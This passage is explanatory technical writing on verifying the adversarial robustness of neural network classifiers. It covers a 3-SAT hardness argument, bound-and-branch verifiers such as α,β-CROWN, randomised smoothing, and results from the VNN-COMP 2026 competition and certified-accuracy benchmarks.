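The attacker starts from the input whose entries are all 0.5, which is in class 1, and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Class 2 can tie with class 1 only if every clause value is 1 and every penalty is 0, which means the attacker has found a satisfying assignment. A fast method for proving robustness would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

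The result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program on a prototype network with 300 ReLUs that helps drones avoid collisions. They often found that fixing the states of about 10% of the ReLUs settled the others. A larger budget slows the proof because it leaves more ReLUs unstable. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and about four hours with 0.1.

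### Bounding and branching

Most of the leading programs first compute a quick lower bound on g_y − g_j over all allowed inputs, rather than solving the exact problem at once. If the bound is positive, the proof for rival j is complete. If not, they divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately.

Suppose the input is a single number a between −1 and 1, and the lead of class y over its only rival is

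D(a) = 1.2 − 2 max(a, 0) + max(2a − 1, 0)

The true minimum is 0.2, so the classifier is robust. There are three increasingly careful ways to look for a proof:

1. **Intervals.** Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so D is at least 1.2 − 2 + 0 = −0.8. This bound treats the ReLUs as if they could take their worst values independently.
2. **Linear bounds.** On this range, max(a, 0) is at most (a + 1)/2, and max(2a − 1, 0) is at least c(2a − 1) for any c between 0 and 1. The best choice, c = 0.5, gives D ≥ −0.3, which is better but still not a proof.
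3. **Branching.** If a is at most 0, both ReLUs are inactive and D = 1.2. If a is at least 0, the first ReLU equals a, and choosing c = 1 gives D ≥ 1.2 − 2a + 2a − 1 = 0.2. The bound is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

The program α,β-CROWN works this way on a much larger scale. It propagates linear bounds through all the layers on a GPU, improves slopes such as c by gradient ascent, and includes the constraints from each branch in the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming.

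A method that stops after the first bound is *incomplete*, meaning it may fail to prove robustness when the classifier is robust. Branching makes it *complete* for ReLU networks, because the problem is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state. With a time limit, even a complete method leaves some cases undecided.

### Randomised smoothing

Instead of analysing a complicated classifier, one can replace its discriminant functions with others that change slowly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise to the input. Let C be any base classifier and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The new score of class c is

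p_c(x) = the probability that C(x + ε) = c

and the *smoothed classifier* outputs the class with the highest p_c. If class y has probability p_y at x0 and the strongest rival has probability p_j, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_j))

can change the output. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

This is another Lipschitz bound. Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, using Φ⁻¹(p_c) as the score does not change the classifier's decisions. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that these transformed scores change by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The difference between two such scores therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the lead by this rate gives R. Replacing p_j with p_t gives the radius within which the same argument rules out target t.

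Suppose the three-class example has only classes 1 and 2, with x0 = (0, 0) and σ = 0.5. Noise moves the input past the boundary at a = 1 with probability 0.023, so p_1 is about 0.977 and p_2 about 0.023. The radius is 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1, which is the exact distance from x0 to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for any two-class linear classifier, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed for an arbitrary base classifier when only the two probabilities are known.

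For a neural network, one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if every copy receives the same label, about 100,000 copies are needed to guarantee a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence.

With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct on 67% of images and provably robust on 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the best classifier was provably robust on 12% of images, but it used more noise and its ordinary accuracy was 44%. The method works with any base network, including ones far too large for the exact methods of the time. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base network may still be easy to attack. In practice, the smoothed classifier estimates its output from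 samples and can abstain when the result is too close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain even within the guaranteed radius.

### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verification programs. Each problem defines a counterexample, which for robustness is a successful untargeted attack. A program earns 10 points for finding a counterexample or proving that none exists, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

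The main track had 3,373 problems, some of them for tasks other than classification. The table compares the top three programs with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs an attack and computes linear bounds but does not branch.

| Program | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
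| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Its simpler hardware and lack of tuning may explain part of the difference, but proofs need the more elaborate methods. Vibecheck, which placed second, was built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

The winner's 94% success rate applies to the organisers' benchmarks and does not show that verifiers can handle 94% of ordinary networks. The benchmark problems were chosen to suit the competition and often have small budgets or small networks. The two vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and their budget is 1/255 per pixel value. Other networks are larger, including image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and one with 138 million, but some of the problems for the largest allow changes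 to only a single pixel.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The results list one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug in its counterexample output. One benchmark tests correctness with 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using a translation inspired by the one in *Reluplex*. Rounding also causes problems near a boundary, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include proofs that a separate program could check.

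### The remaining gap

One of the competition's benchmarks comes from a larger test of six image classifiers trained to make their robustness provable. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to those proved robust, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

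| Classifier | Data and budget | Accuracy without attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
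| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For CNN-7 at 2/255, the robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The upper figure includes the undecided images, for which the verifier's own search found no counterexamples. More computing time could raise the lower figure or reduce the upper one.

At the same budget, the gap is too large to tell which of the two classifiers is more robust. CNN-7's proved accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide version has the higher upper bound, so it could be more robust if most of its undecided images are robust.

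The gap is smaller at 8/255, but the classifiers are much less accurate. The TRADES network described earlier kept an accuracy of 53.07% under attack at that budget, well above the 36.83% that CNN-7 could reach at best. However, no proof guarantees the TRADES network's accuracy.
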